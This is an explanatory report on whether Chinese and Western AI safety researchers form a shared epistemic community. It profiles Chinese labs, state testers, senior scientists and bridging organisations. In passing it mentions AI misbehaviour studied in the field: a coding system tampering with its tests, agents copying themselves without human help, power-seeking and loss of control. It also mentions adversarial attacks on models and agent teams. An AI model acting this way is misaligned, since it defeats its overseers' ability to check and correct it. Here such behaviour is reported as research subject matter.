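# Chinese and Non-Western Researchers in the International AI Safety Network

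## What makes a group of experts an epistemic community, and must it cross borders?

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Political scientists use the term to explain how specialists influence governments on technical problems such as ozone depletion, whaling and nuclear weapons. Specialists in China, the West and elsewhere now study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 senior Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It is an open question whether these specialists form one epistemic community or several whose members sometimes sign the same documents. "Chinese" and "Western" refer throughout to the institution where a person works, not to nationality or ancestry.

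AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Researchers disagree about its boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simple view that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They point out that researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower and mainly about catastrophes from future systems. The definition affects who counts as a member of the field. For example, someone who studies discriminatory hiring software is an AI safety researcher on the simple view but may not be on the narrower one.

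Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding system that is rewarded whenever its program passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also requires the system's behaviour to stay acceptable even in the worst case, including under deliberate attack and in situations unlike its training. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is mainly a concern with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a weak system with the wrong goal is usually easy to switch off.

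### Haas's four criteria

The standard definition comes from *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the political scientist Peter Haas's opening essay for a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. It defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Such people matter most when officials are uncertain. A crisis or an unfamiliar technical problem can leave officials unsure what will happen, and even what their own country's interests are. They turn to specialists for an interpretation, which tends to last if some of those specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies. Besides having expertise and access, members must share four things that Haas lists.

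For Peter Haas, members of an epistemic community must share values, meaning principled beliefs that give them a reason to act. These shared values distinguish an epistemic community from a profession. In his example, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians could be an epistemic community because they contribute to projects that follow from the views they prefer. Machine learning researchers in Beijing and Berkeley share a profession whatever they think about AI risk. Evidence of shared values would have to be more specific, such as researchers in both places giving the protection of people everywhere as their reason for the work and turning down projects that conflict with it. If one group understood safety mainly as keeping its own state ahead, or as keeping public order at home, that would be evidence against shared values.

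Members must also agree on what causes the problem, because that agreement connects a policy to the result they expect from it. In AI safety, they might believe that training rewards behaviour that looks good to an evaluator, that a capable system can look good without having the intended goal, and that ordinary testing will therefore miss some dangerous systems. Researchers who accept each step have reason to support the same kind of test. Agreeing that AI is risky is not enough, because one researcher may be thinking of fraud and another of systems that resist shutdown. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. He illustrates the difference with a study of whaling from the same issue, which separates whale scientists from both whaling industry managers and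 environmental campaigners. Applying his distinction to AI safety means looking for people who changed their advice when a result contradicted their beliefs.

Shared notions of validity are a group's own criteria for deciding what counts as knowledge. Researchers have them if they use one another's test sets, repeat one another's experiments and give up a claim for the same reasons. The evidence on AI safety is thin and partly discouraging. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by others to make a system misbehave) of its central claim. He did the coding alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in substance, though he set a low bar for that. Alignment researchers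 therefore seem to check one another's work rarely, but they may still have common standards, since a group can share lax ones.

A split over where knowledge comes from would do more damage. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If one researcher lets a forum post settle a question and another accepts only a peer-reviewed paper, they disagree about what makes a claim valid, even when they agree about AI. Haas requires only tests that the group itself accepts, and he says that expert consensus is not necessarily truth. Calling AI safety researchers an epistemic community therefore does not mean endorsing their claims.

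The common policy enterprise is a set of shared practices that members direct at the problem, presumably because they think this will make people better off. Drafting the same testing standards would count, as would pressing different governments for the same limit on dangerous capabilities. Signing a statement that safety is important counts for little, since people who give their governments opposite advice can both sign it. If safety researchers in two countries were each urging their own government to get ahead of the other, that would be strong evidence against a common enterprise.

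Few real groups will clearly meet all of these criteria. Haas allows for intense argument inside a community. He also describes an in-between case from efforts to control pollution in the Mediterranean, where several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with the ecological epistemic community. They shared some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns but not its full set of values and beliefs, and he did not count them as members. Chinese and Western AI safety researchers could likewise be allies without being one community. It is hard to say exactly where the line falls. Haas gives no threshold, and Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had evolved little since 1992 and that most research on it focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

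### National and transnational communities

Haas's definition of an epistemic community does not mention geography, and he says that such communities "need not be transnational". Writers often treat crossing borders as part of the definition, an easy mistake because Haas was introducing a volume about coordination between states and much of his essay concerns transnational networks. A national community may direct its work largely towards one country. It can become transnational over time, as its ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact. Its members do not have to hold regular formal meetings.

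Haas expects a transnational community to have much more sustained and intense influence than a national one, because its ideas have more routes into government. They may become established in an international organisation, or in the agencies of one state, whose officials then spread them to other states. But he says that how far states act on experts' preferences still depends heavily on the distribution of power among those states.

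A group can be an epistemic community without crossing a border. Chinese AI safety researchers could form one without any foreign co-authors, and so could American researchers. For the two groups to form a single community, the four criteria must hold across both groups, not just within each, because each group might have firm values and clear causal beliefs that differ from the other's.

Haas thinks that if people in different countries have common policy agendas and collaborate without material interests that bind them together, this would strongly suggest an epistemic community with transnational membership. The condition about material interests is the difficult one for AI, because researchers can share employers and grants, and most have a career interest in well-known co-authors. A joint paper from two offices of the same company is weak evidence of what its authors believe. Collaboration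 that brings researchers neither money nor promotion, on a subject their governments would rather they left alone, would be much better evidence.

### How arms control ideas reached the Soviet Union

In *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same issue as Haas's essay, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) studied nuclear arms control, a case in which expert ideas did cross a hostile border. He begins by noting that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so they formed their expectations from causal theories and abstract models. An American epistemic community built those models.

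The ideas took shape around 1960 at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. The central argument was roughly that two enemies could both be safer if they agreed to leave themselves open to retaliation. A nuclear war might begin because each side feared that the other would strike first. That fear shrinks if each side can absorb an attack and still retaliate, since then neither gains by going first. Missile defence upsets this balance because a country with good defences might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. Its rival, seeing this coming, would build more missiles.

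Haas's criteria are fairly easy to find here. The experts wanted to avoid nuclear war without giving up deterrence. They blamed unstable forces for the danger, tested their arguments with game theory and calculations of what would survive an attack, and wanted negotiated limits. They disagreed about much else, and Adler describes the community as a collection of factions that held some common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. This suggests that AI safety researchers can also count as a community without agreeing on everything.

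The American government took up the ideas first. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had taken part in the early discussions, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Meanwhile, American scientists put the case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. Soviet leaders were slow to accept it. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive the arms race. Kosygin saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people and was unmoved. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which at first allowed each to defend two sites. Adler traces the treaty to expectations that American experts worked out at home and Washington adopted as its basis for negotiation.

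It is unclear how much persuasion mattered, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the treaty. By 1969 the United States was preparing to build its own missile defence, and racing a richer rival in that technology would have been expensive. A Soviet official could support the treaty without believing the theory behind it. Haas also uses Adler's case as his example of *national* communities, one American and one Soviet. On that reading, the idea spread and the treaty followed without the American and Soviet experts ever forming a single community.

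Some people who work on AI have taken the case as a model. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and likens the arms controllers to the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. One writer on the forum reports having already drawn on Adler for lessons about military AI. The comparison works for a small group with a theory and access to government, but it leaves out the Soviet side, where somebody also had to find the theory worth using.

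### Two earlier applications to AI

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed political campaigning by people in AI between 2013 and 2019, much of it through open letters. By the time he wrote, some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and more than 8,000 people had signed another 2015 letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. Belfield judged that the AI community fitted Haas's framework because it had a recognised claim to expertise, strong shared causal beliefs and notions of validity, and common policy projects.

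Belfield then used five conditions from Cross to assess how persuasive such a community was likely to be. Experts are more persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when they have access to decision-makers, when they get involved early or while the debate is still technical, when their aims fit existing institutional norms and rest on data that people respect, and when they are more credible and united than their competitors. Belfield thought that the AI community met these conditions for the time being. He expected its opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became more familiar and more political, and he left open whether the community would stay united.

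Belfield judges the AI community against Haas's criteria in only a few sentences, and most of his evidence shows people campaigning together without showing what each of them believed about causes. His "AI community" is also very broad. It includes graduate students, NGO workers, campaigners and some technology workers as well as researchers, whereas Haas had in mind fairly small networks and took care to separate them from social movements. Belfield's other framework, worker bargaining, can explain some of the same events without a shared theory, because employees with rare skills have leverage whether or not they form an epistemic community. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and Google then announced that it would not renew the contract.

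Belfield says he concentrates on company and university labs in the United States and Europe. He mentions Asia in connection with projects that people in the AI community opposed. In 2018 fifty signatories pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons collaboration, and Google staff protested against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Neither episode is evidence of what Korean or Chinese researchers believed.

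*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a much smaller community, which grew out of effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) and the study of existential risk. Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where this community makes and spreads knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read the forums, use them to choose a career, join an AI company, and keep reading safety papers that other members post there. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that practices like these fuse the members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, also helped the community, paying for many of its organisations and projects in 2022 before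 his exchange went bankrupt that year.

This study covers shared values, and how members come to trust a claim, in much more depth than Belfield. But it defines an epistemic community more loosely, by shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, without Haas's separate conditions on causal beliefs and policy. It also follows a single lineage. It opens with an imaginary student at an American university, mentions policymakers only on the two sides of the Atlantic, and leaves aside parallel communities, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. It therefore can't show whether a researcher in Beijing who reached the subject by another route, and never used the forums, belongs to the same community. Haas would not rule that researcher out, because he expects members to come from a variety of disciplines and backgrounds and looks at what they believe now.

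In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that much of the field has its roots in American anti-China sentiment, in particular the worry that China will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). If most Western safety researchers were motivated this way, the criterion of shared values would be hard to meet, because it is hard to share a purpose with colleagues whose success looks like a threat. But the movement's funders or loudest advocates may have different motives from the people who write its technical papers.

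### Five measures

Neither study was designed to find out what Chinese researchers believe, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Nobody can observe a shared belief directly, but researchers show signs of one in how they use words, whom they write with, what they sign and what they tell their governments.

Shared concepts are most relevant to Haas's criteria of shared values and causal beliefs. Chinese and Western researchers share concepts if they use terms such as "safety" and "loss of control" for the same things and explain the dangers by the same mechanisms. Joint papers are more relevant to his criterion of shared standards of validity, since co-authors have to agree on a method and on what the result means. Studies usually count cross-border co-authorship, meaning papers whose authors list institutions in at least two countries. Haas's caution about material interests applies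 to all of this evidence.

Joint declarations show what people will publicly endorse. A signature is more informative when the text is specific, though people can sign the same text for different reasons, as they did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Common policy aims are a check on the declarations, since a scientist who signs a call for international limits abroad and asks for the same limits at home probably meant it.

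Haas's argument depends on experts being independent, although independence is not one of his four criteria. He cites atmospheric scientists at a company who kept to their scientific beliefs against the firm's immediate economic needs, and he gives Trofim Lysenko's evolutionary studies in the Soviet Union as a case in which political norms came to control the science. Agreement between two researchers is weak evidence of shared belief if one of them could not safely have disagreed. The obvious source of pressure in China is the state, while in the West it is more often an employer, since many alignment researchers work for the companies that build frontier AI.

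## Who are the Chinese AI safety researchers, and how are they connected to colleagues abroad?

Most of the Chinese scientists best known abroad for warning about AI do not run China's technical safety research. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Much of the experimental work comes from other professors' laboratories, a large state-backed institute in Shanghai and a few company teams. Governance scholars advise officials, and government bodies test models and write standards. Because these people do different jobs and meet foreign colleagues in different places, a friendship between two senior scientists is weak evidence of what laboratory researchers believe.

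### The laboratories

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) is the best guide to technical AI safety research in the country. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, looked for research groups whose senior members had guided at least three papers on the safety of frontier AI in about a year. It found 11, most in universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai.

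Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University works on alignment, including weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one's answers. This might eventually help people supervise systems whose work they can't check themselves. Yang also writes about sociotechnical alignment, which covers the social questions involved in deciding how an AI system should behave. Researchers at another Peking University laboratory study what happens inside language models, and found that they could recover a model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity.

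One of Tsinghua's several groups, led by Huang Minlie, works on conversational systems and large general-purpose models. Researchers in the university's statistical AI group worked with the company RealAI to test whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The same group devised an attack on teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, whose founding dean is Zhang Ya-Qin, has argued for a broad idea of alignment, in which an agent should follow its user's intentions but also adapt to its surroundings and respect limits on money and time.

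Shanghai AI Lab, which Zhou Bowen directs, accounts for roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The government backs the Lab, which also builds the InternLM models, so safety is only part of its work. One of its test sets, SALAD-Bench, has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another, FLAMES, adds Chinese values such as harmony to the usual tests of harmlessness. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reports that the Lab's widely used evaluation platform, OpenCompass, also runs tests from elsewhere, including TruthfulQA, which researchers at Oxford and OpenAI wrote to find out whether models repeat common falsehoods. The Lab's use of outside tests is modest but direct evidence for Haas's criterion of shared tests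 of validity.

Fudan University, also in Shanghai, has a language-processing group that has worked on making models forget dangerous material, on watermarks that identify machine-written text, and on the risks of letting models use software tools. A separate Fudan group around Pan Xudong studies whether AI agents can copy themselves without human help, which concerns loss of control much more directly than most Chinese safety work does. Tianjin University's language group works on a similar subject and has a test set for "power-seeking", "self-awareness" and cooperation with other AI systems.

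Two of Concordia AI's 11 groups are hard to describe simply as Chinese. One is the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but researchers in the United States did the work that earned the team its place among the 11. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, put one of the team's papers on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. The other group is Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. It worked with the University of Science and Technology of China to build a test of how scientific AI might help someone misuse chemistry.

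### Company teams and state bodies

Company teams are harder to judge because they publish so little about their own models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to 31 of those models, and the company had published the result by launch day for only nine. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Chinese companies may test in private, so the count is much better evidence of how much they disclose than of how much they test.

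Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* noted a new Alibaba report on the company's alignment measures, red teaming and content screening. In October 2026 Concordia AI wrote about a new safety department at ByteDance. But foreign researchers have very little to read about the standards these teams apply.

The main state tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has evaluated AI systems since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks a model's output for gender bias, violence and breaches of "public order and morality". Some tests also look for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which Elmgren and Guest read as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. They also note that a CAICT report on the platform cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that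 AI might take over. Companies probably take part so they can show customers a good score. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a first batch of assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), part of China's national standards body, decides much of what such tests should eventually cover. Its AI safety working group first met on 31 March 2026 with Zhou Bowen as chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou also runs one of the country's most productive safety laboratories. One vice-chair is CAICT's Wei Kai, and another comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. TC260 has also published a 90-page study of AI agent safety, which Concordia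 AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises.

### Senior scientists and governance scholars

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) profiles four people who have done most to bring frontier AI risks into Chinese policy. All four had standing with the government before they took up the subject abroad.

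Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI and an undergraduate programme that has supplied many founders and staff to Chinese AI start-ups, and President Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. He has also given his warnings at home, telling the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people were creating a new and far more powerful species, and that if they did nothing "we are going to be eliminated". He gave a Chinese audience at a government-backed event much the same message he gave his foreign colleagues, which makes it more likely that he believes it.

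Zeng Yi, at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety. He sits on a national committee for AI governance and has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models, so he is partly a technical researcher. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan; Berkeley Investigates Qwen "Lying"* (Colville, 2026) reports that Zeng told the Communist Party's newspaper in January 2026 that today's safety methods would probably fail on superintelligent AI. He called on countries to slow the race towards it.

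Xue Lan, a policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 a government advisory body he chaired published ethical norms for AI, among them that AI always remain under human control. He later led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treated AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country but that none will pay for adequately alone.

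Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In 2019 she led work on AI principles that already called for systems to be safe and controllable. She is a diplomat by training, so on a strict reading of Haas she may be an ally of the experts rather than a member of their community. She has disagreed publicly with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu accepts that open models may be easier to misuse but argues that their transparency helps people find problems.

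Zhang Ya-Qin founded IDAIS with Yao, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yet Colville reports that in December 2025 Zhang expected AI to take at least another 20 years to match people. Someone with that forecast can still want red lines now, but may feel less urgency than a colleague who expects human-level AI in two years.

### The size of the field

In spring 2024 Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from an average of six a month in the seven months before that. At those rates, the total was about 130 papers. Alignment was the most common subject, and relatively few papers covered interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

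The count depends heavily on Concordia AI's selection criteria. It included only papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial Chinese authorship and dealt with large models or AI for scientific research. This excluded much safety work on smaller models, which Concordia AI says partly explains the shortage of interpretability papers. Some of the preprints had not been peer reviewed. A rise in the count could reflect researchers moving from small models to large ones while studying the same questions, though Concordia AI did see growing interest in newer topics such as chemical misuse and power-seeking.

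To find the groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who in this field have usually guided the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers held that position on at least three papers. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11, even though the number of papers was rising, because Concordia AI had adopted much stricter criteria for inclusion. It removed five groups with too few recent papers, merged two Tsinghua groups that Huang led, and added four new ones. Eight of the 11 had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who was among the most-cited 2 per cent in the field. Those honours recognise whole careers, and Concordia AI itself calls them incomplete and lagging measures.

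Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July 2026, with an interactive website. ChinaTalk also describes Chinese technical safety research as still growing in 2026. The fall from 13 groups to 11 is a good reason to be careful when comparing editions, because a stricter definition can hide growth and a looser one can exaggerate it. The number of papers per month is the safer comparison, as long as the rules for choosing papers stay the same.

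More papers do not necessarily mean more people with careers in AI safety. ChinaTalk's writer, who has lived in Beijing, met plenty of graduates who wanted to work on the subject full-time but found almost nowhere to do it outside a poorly funded doctorate or a handful of posts. The writer estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety amounts to $250–600 million a year, and finds almost no Chinese equivalent. The gap is hard to fill from abroad because a 2016 Chinese law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the years that followed, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90 per cent of their money from abroad to getting about the same share at home. Young researchers in China usually need the backing of a university or state laboratory to pursue a question, while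 those in London or San Francisco can spend years at a small non-profit on one that no official or company cares about yet.

### How the ties formed

Many of the personal ties are older than the current interest in AI safety. Yao earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard and was a professor at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang has a doctorate from George Washington University and spent years at Microsoft before becoming president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Xue did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Zhou worked at IBM in the United States, and Yang Yaodong did his doctorate at University College London. Scientists who studied abroad have foreign colleagues who will answer an invitation, though a foreign degree doesn't make anyone worry about AI. Some foreigners also study in China. Xue is dean of the Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua that draws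 about 80 per cent of its students from outside China.

Conferences then gave these people a reason to talk about safety in particular. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed institute that trains its own models, held a safety forum at its annual conference in 2023 and 2024. Speakers included Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Elmgren and Guest judged that hosting such events was probably BAAI's greatest contribution to AI safety, ahead of its technical work. BAAI also co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in 2024.

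Chinese researchers also meet foreign colleagues in Track 2 dialogues, which bring together non-officials from rival states, and Track 1.5 dialogues, which officials also attend in a personal capacity. Concordia AI counted eight of these on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to spring 2024, of which only two were mainly about frontier AI safety. Fu's centre at Tsinghua runs a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Participants in that dialogue may discuss weapons without discussing alignment.

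Chinese and foreign engineers have also had contact through technical standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental organisation, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Staff at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, wrote most of the standard on language models. Contributors and reviewers across the two standards came from Baidu, Tencent, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This contact gets little attention, but it is closely relevant to whether both sides accept the same tests.

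Politics limits these connections. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and American legislators have proposed curbs on joint AI research with China. Other countries have been more willing to engage. Singer and colleagues note that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red teaming and that Britain's AI Security Institute has approached Chinese organisations.

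### Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum

Two small organisations arrange a good deal of the contact that is specifically about frontier risks. One of them, Concordia AI, calls itself a social enterprise and explains each side to the other. A typical example is *AI Policy in China*, a talk by its staff member Kwan Yee Ng, published by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California. Ng explained China's rules for registering AI services and suggested that regulators could later use the same process to ask about biological weapons.

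Concordia AI does the same work on a larger scale through its annual reports and English-language newsletter. Brian Tse, its chief executive, gave the 2023 report to other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that year. Staff later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, Brookings and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Concordia AI also holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In 2026 the speakers included Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

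Concordia AI also does technical work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists a study of more than 20 models across seven kinds of risk, to which Concordia AI staff contributed, and a risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks how models change over time. For the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. After releasing a new version of the platform in July, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from any changes the new version made to the tests.

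Concordia AI is one of the few organisations that work with both a Chinese ministry's think tank and the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review chaired by Bengio. Its staff member Ng was on the writing team of the first report, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists her among its contributors. In China, Concordia AI has worked with CAICT, the ministry's think tank, to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks.

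The Safe AI Forum has the narrower job of organising IDAIS. In March 2026 its chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI, where they held a joint seminar and talked with Yao and others. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions academic exchanges but no joint research project. A few months later Yao and Zhang were in London for the fifth IDAIS meeting, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with an Oxford institute.

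Nobody seems to have measured how much contact passes through these two organisations. A reasonable guess is that they account for a large share of the meetings where senior Chinese and Western scientists discuss catastrophic risk, and a small share of other contact. If both closed, Yao and Bengio could still call each other, and students who had met at a machine learning conference would keep writing papers together. But the dialogues would probably become rarer and harder for newcomers to join.

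English-speaking readers also depend on Concordia AI for much of what they know about Chinese AI safety, including the counts of papers and groups. ChinaTalk used Concordia AI's database to estimate Shanghai AI Lab's share of the work. When Elmgren and Guest described Zhou's concern about loss of control, they cited a video on Concordia AI's YouTube channel. Concordia AI explains its methods openly, and there is no sign that it misleads anyone. But it has an interest in showing that Chinese researchers take AI risks seriously, and very few people abroad would know about a group that it overlooked.

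### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of Chinese institutions, is the network's most visible product inside China. Its founders present it abroad as the country's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

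The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, and some well-connected Chinese experts began to want one too. Remarks by Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, prompted several Chinese panellists at the BAAI conference in June 2024 to welcome the idea. That month Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks they meant.

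In the scramble that followed, new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute that did not yet exist. In September, Zeng showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a national research network of roughly this kind. Meanwhile, the existing institutes were forming an international network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that they initially left China out. CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute was one of the event's two hosts.

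The organisers included the main contenders, Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, rather than choosing one of them. Another member, an industrial development centre under the same ministry as CAICT, has little background in AI and may be there to speak for economic growth. The name is also a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. A document at the launch called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without mentioning that AI might be hard to control, so the Chinese coalition was closer in this respect to the original British idea.

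Singer and colleagues partly support the view that Western ideas persuaded Chinese scientists, who then took them to their government. They believe that CnAISDA's founders are sincerely worried and that it gives them more influence, but that the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Persuasion and diplomatic aims could both have played a part, as they could have in Soviet support for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. CnAISDA shows that a few experts could get official backing for an institution, but it is much weaker evidence that officials share the experts' beliefs about what makes AI dangerous.

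CnAISDA's record since then fits the more cautious view. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned a large domestic audience about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. In October 2026 ChinaTalk still described it as a network of people already employed by Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and others. The British institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA gives foreign officials an obvious body to contact about frontier risks, but they will still need to go to CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab to compare test results.

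## Do Chinese and Western researchers mean the same thing by AI safety?

In technical papers, Chinese and Western researchers mostly mean the same thing by AI safety. Alignment researchers in Beijing and California worry about many of the same failures, give them the same names and often cite the same work. The word "safety" itself differs more, because its Chinese equivalent also means "security", and Chinese regulators apply it to political speech as well as to dangerous machines.

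### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese paper on "AI *anquan*" could be about either. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "This *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), borrows a simple way of telling them apart. Safety means stopping a system from harming what is around it, and security means stopping things around the system from harming it. For example, a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog has a safety problem, while a car that a thief can unlock with a laptop has a security problem.

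The distinction matters because poor security can cause accidents. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, imagines a carmaker claiming that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker then gets past the checks on software updates and changes how the car interprets what it sees. In English, a reviewer could say that a security failure had undermined the safety claim. In Chinese, safety and security are both *anquan*, so Zhao fears that the reviewer would ask only whether the list of hazards was complete, not who might attack the car. He wants engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding people and premises, for security. He would not rename existing laws and standards.

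Zhao complains that Chinese researchers have no standard word for the difference, so they have to explain it each time. He doesn't think they are unaware of it. His car example is hypothetical, and he gives no figures on how often the confusion causes harm.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which may confuse foreign readers more than Chinese ones because they depend on a translator's choice. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) has "security" in its title, but its passage on public concerns starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are about robots harming people. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* uses both words, often close together. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated TC260's 2024 standard for generative AI as "Basic Safety Requirements",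 while other translators call it "security requirements". Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids the choice by printing both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

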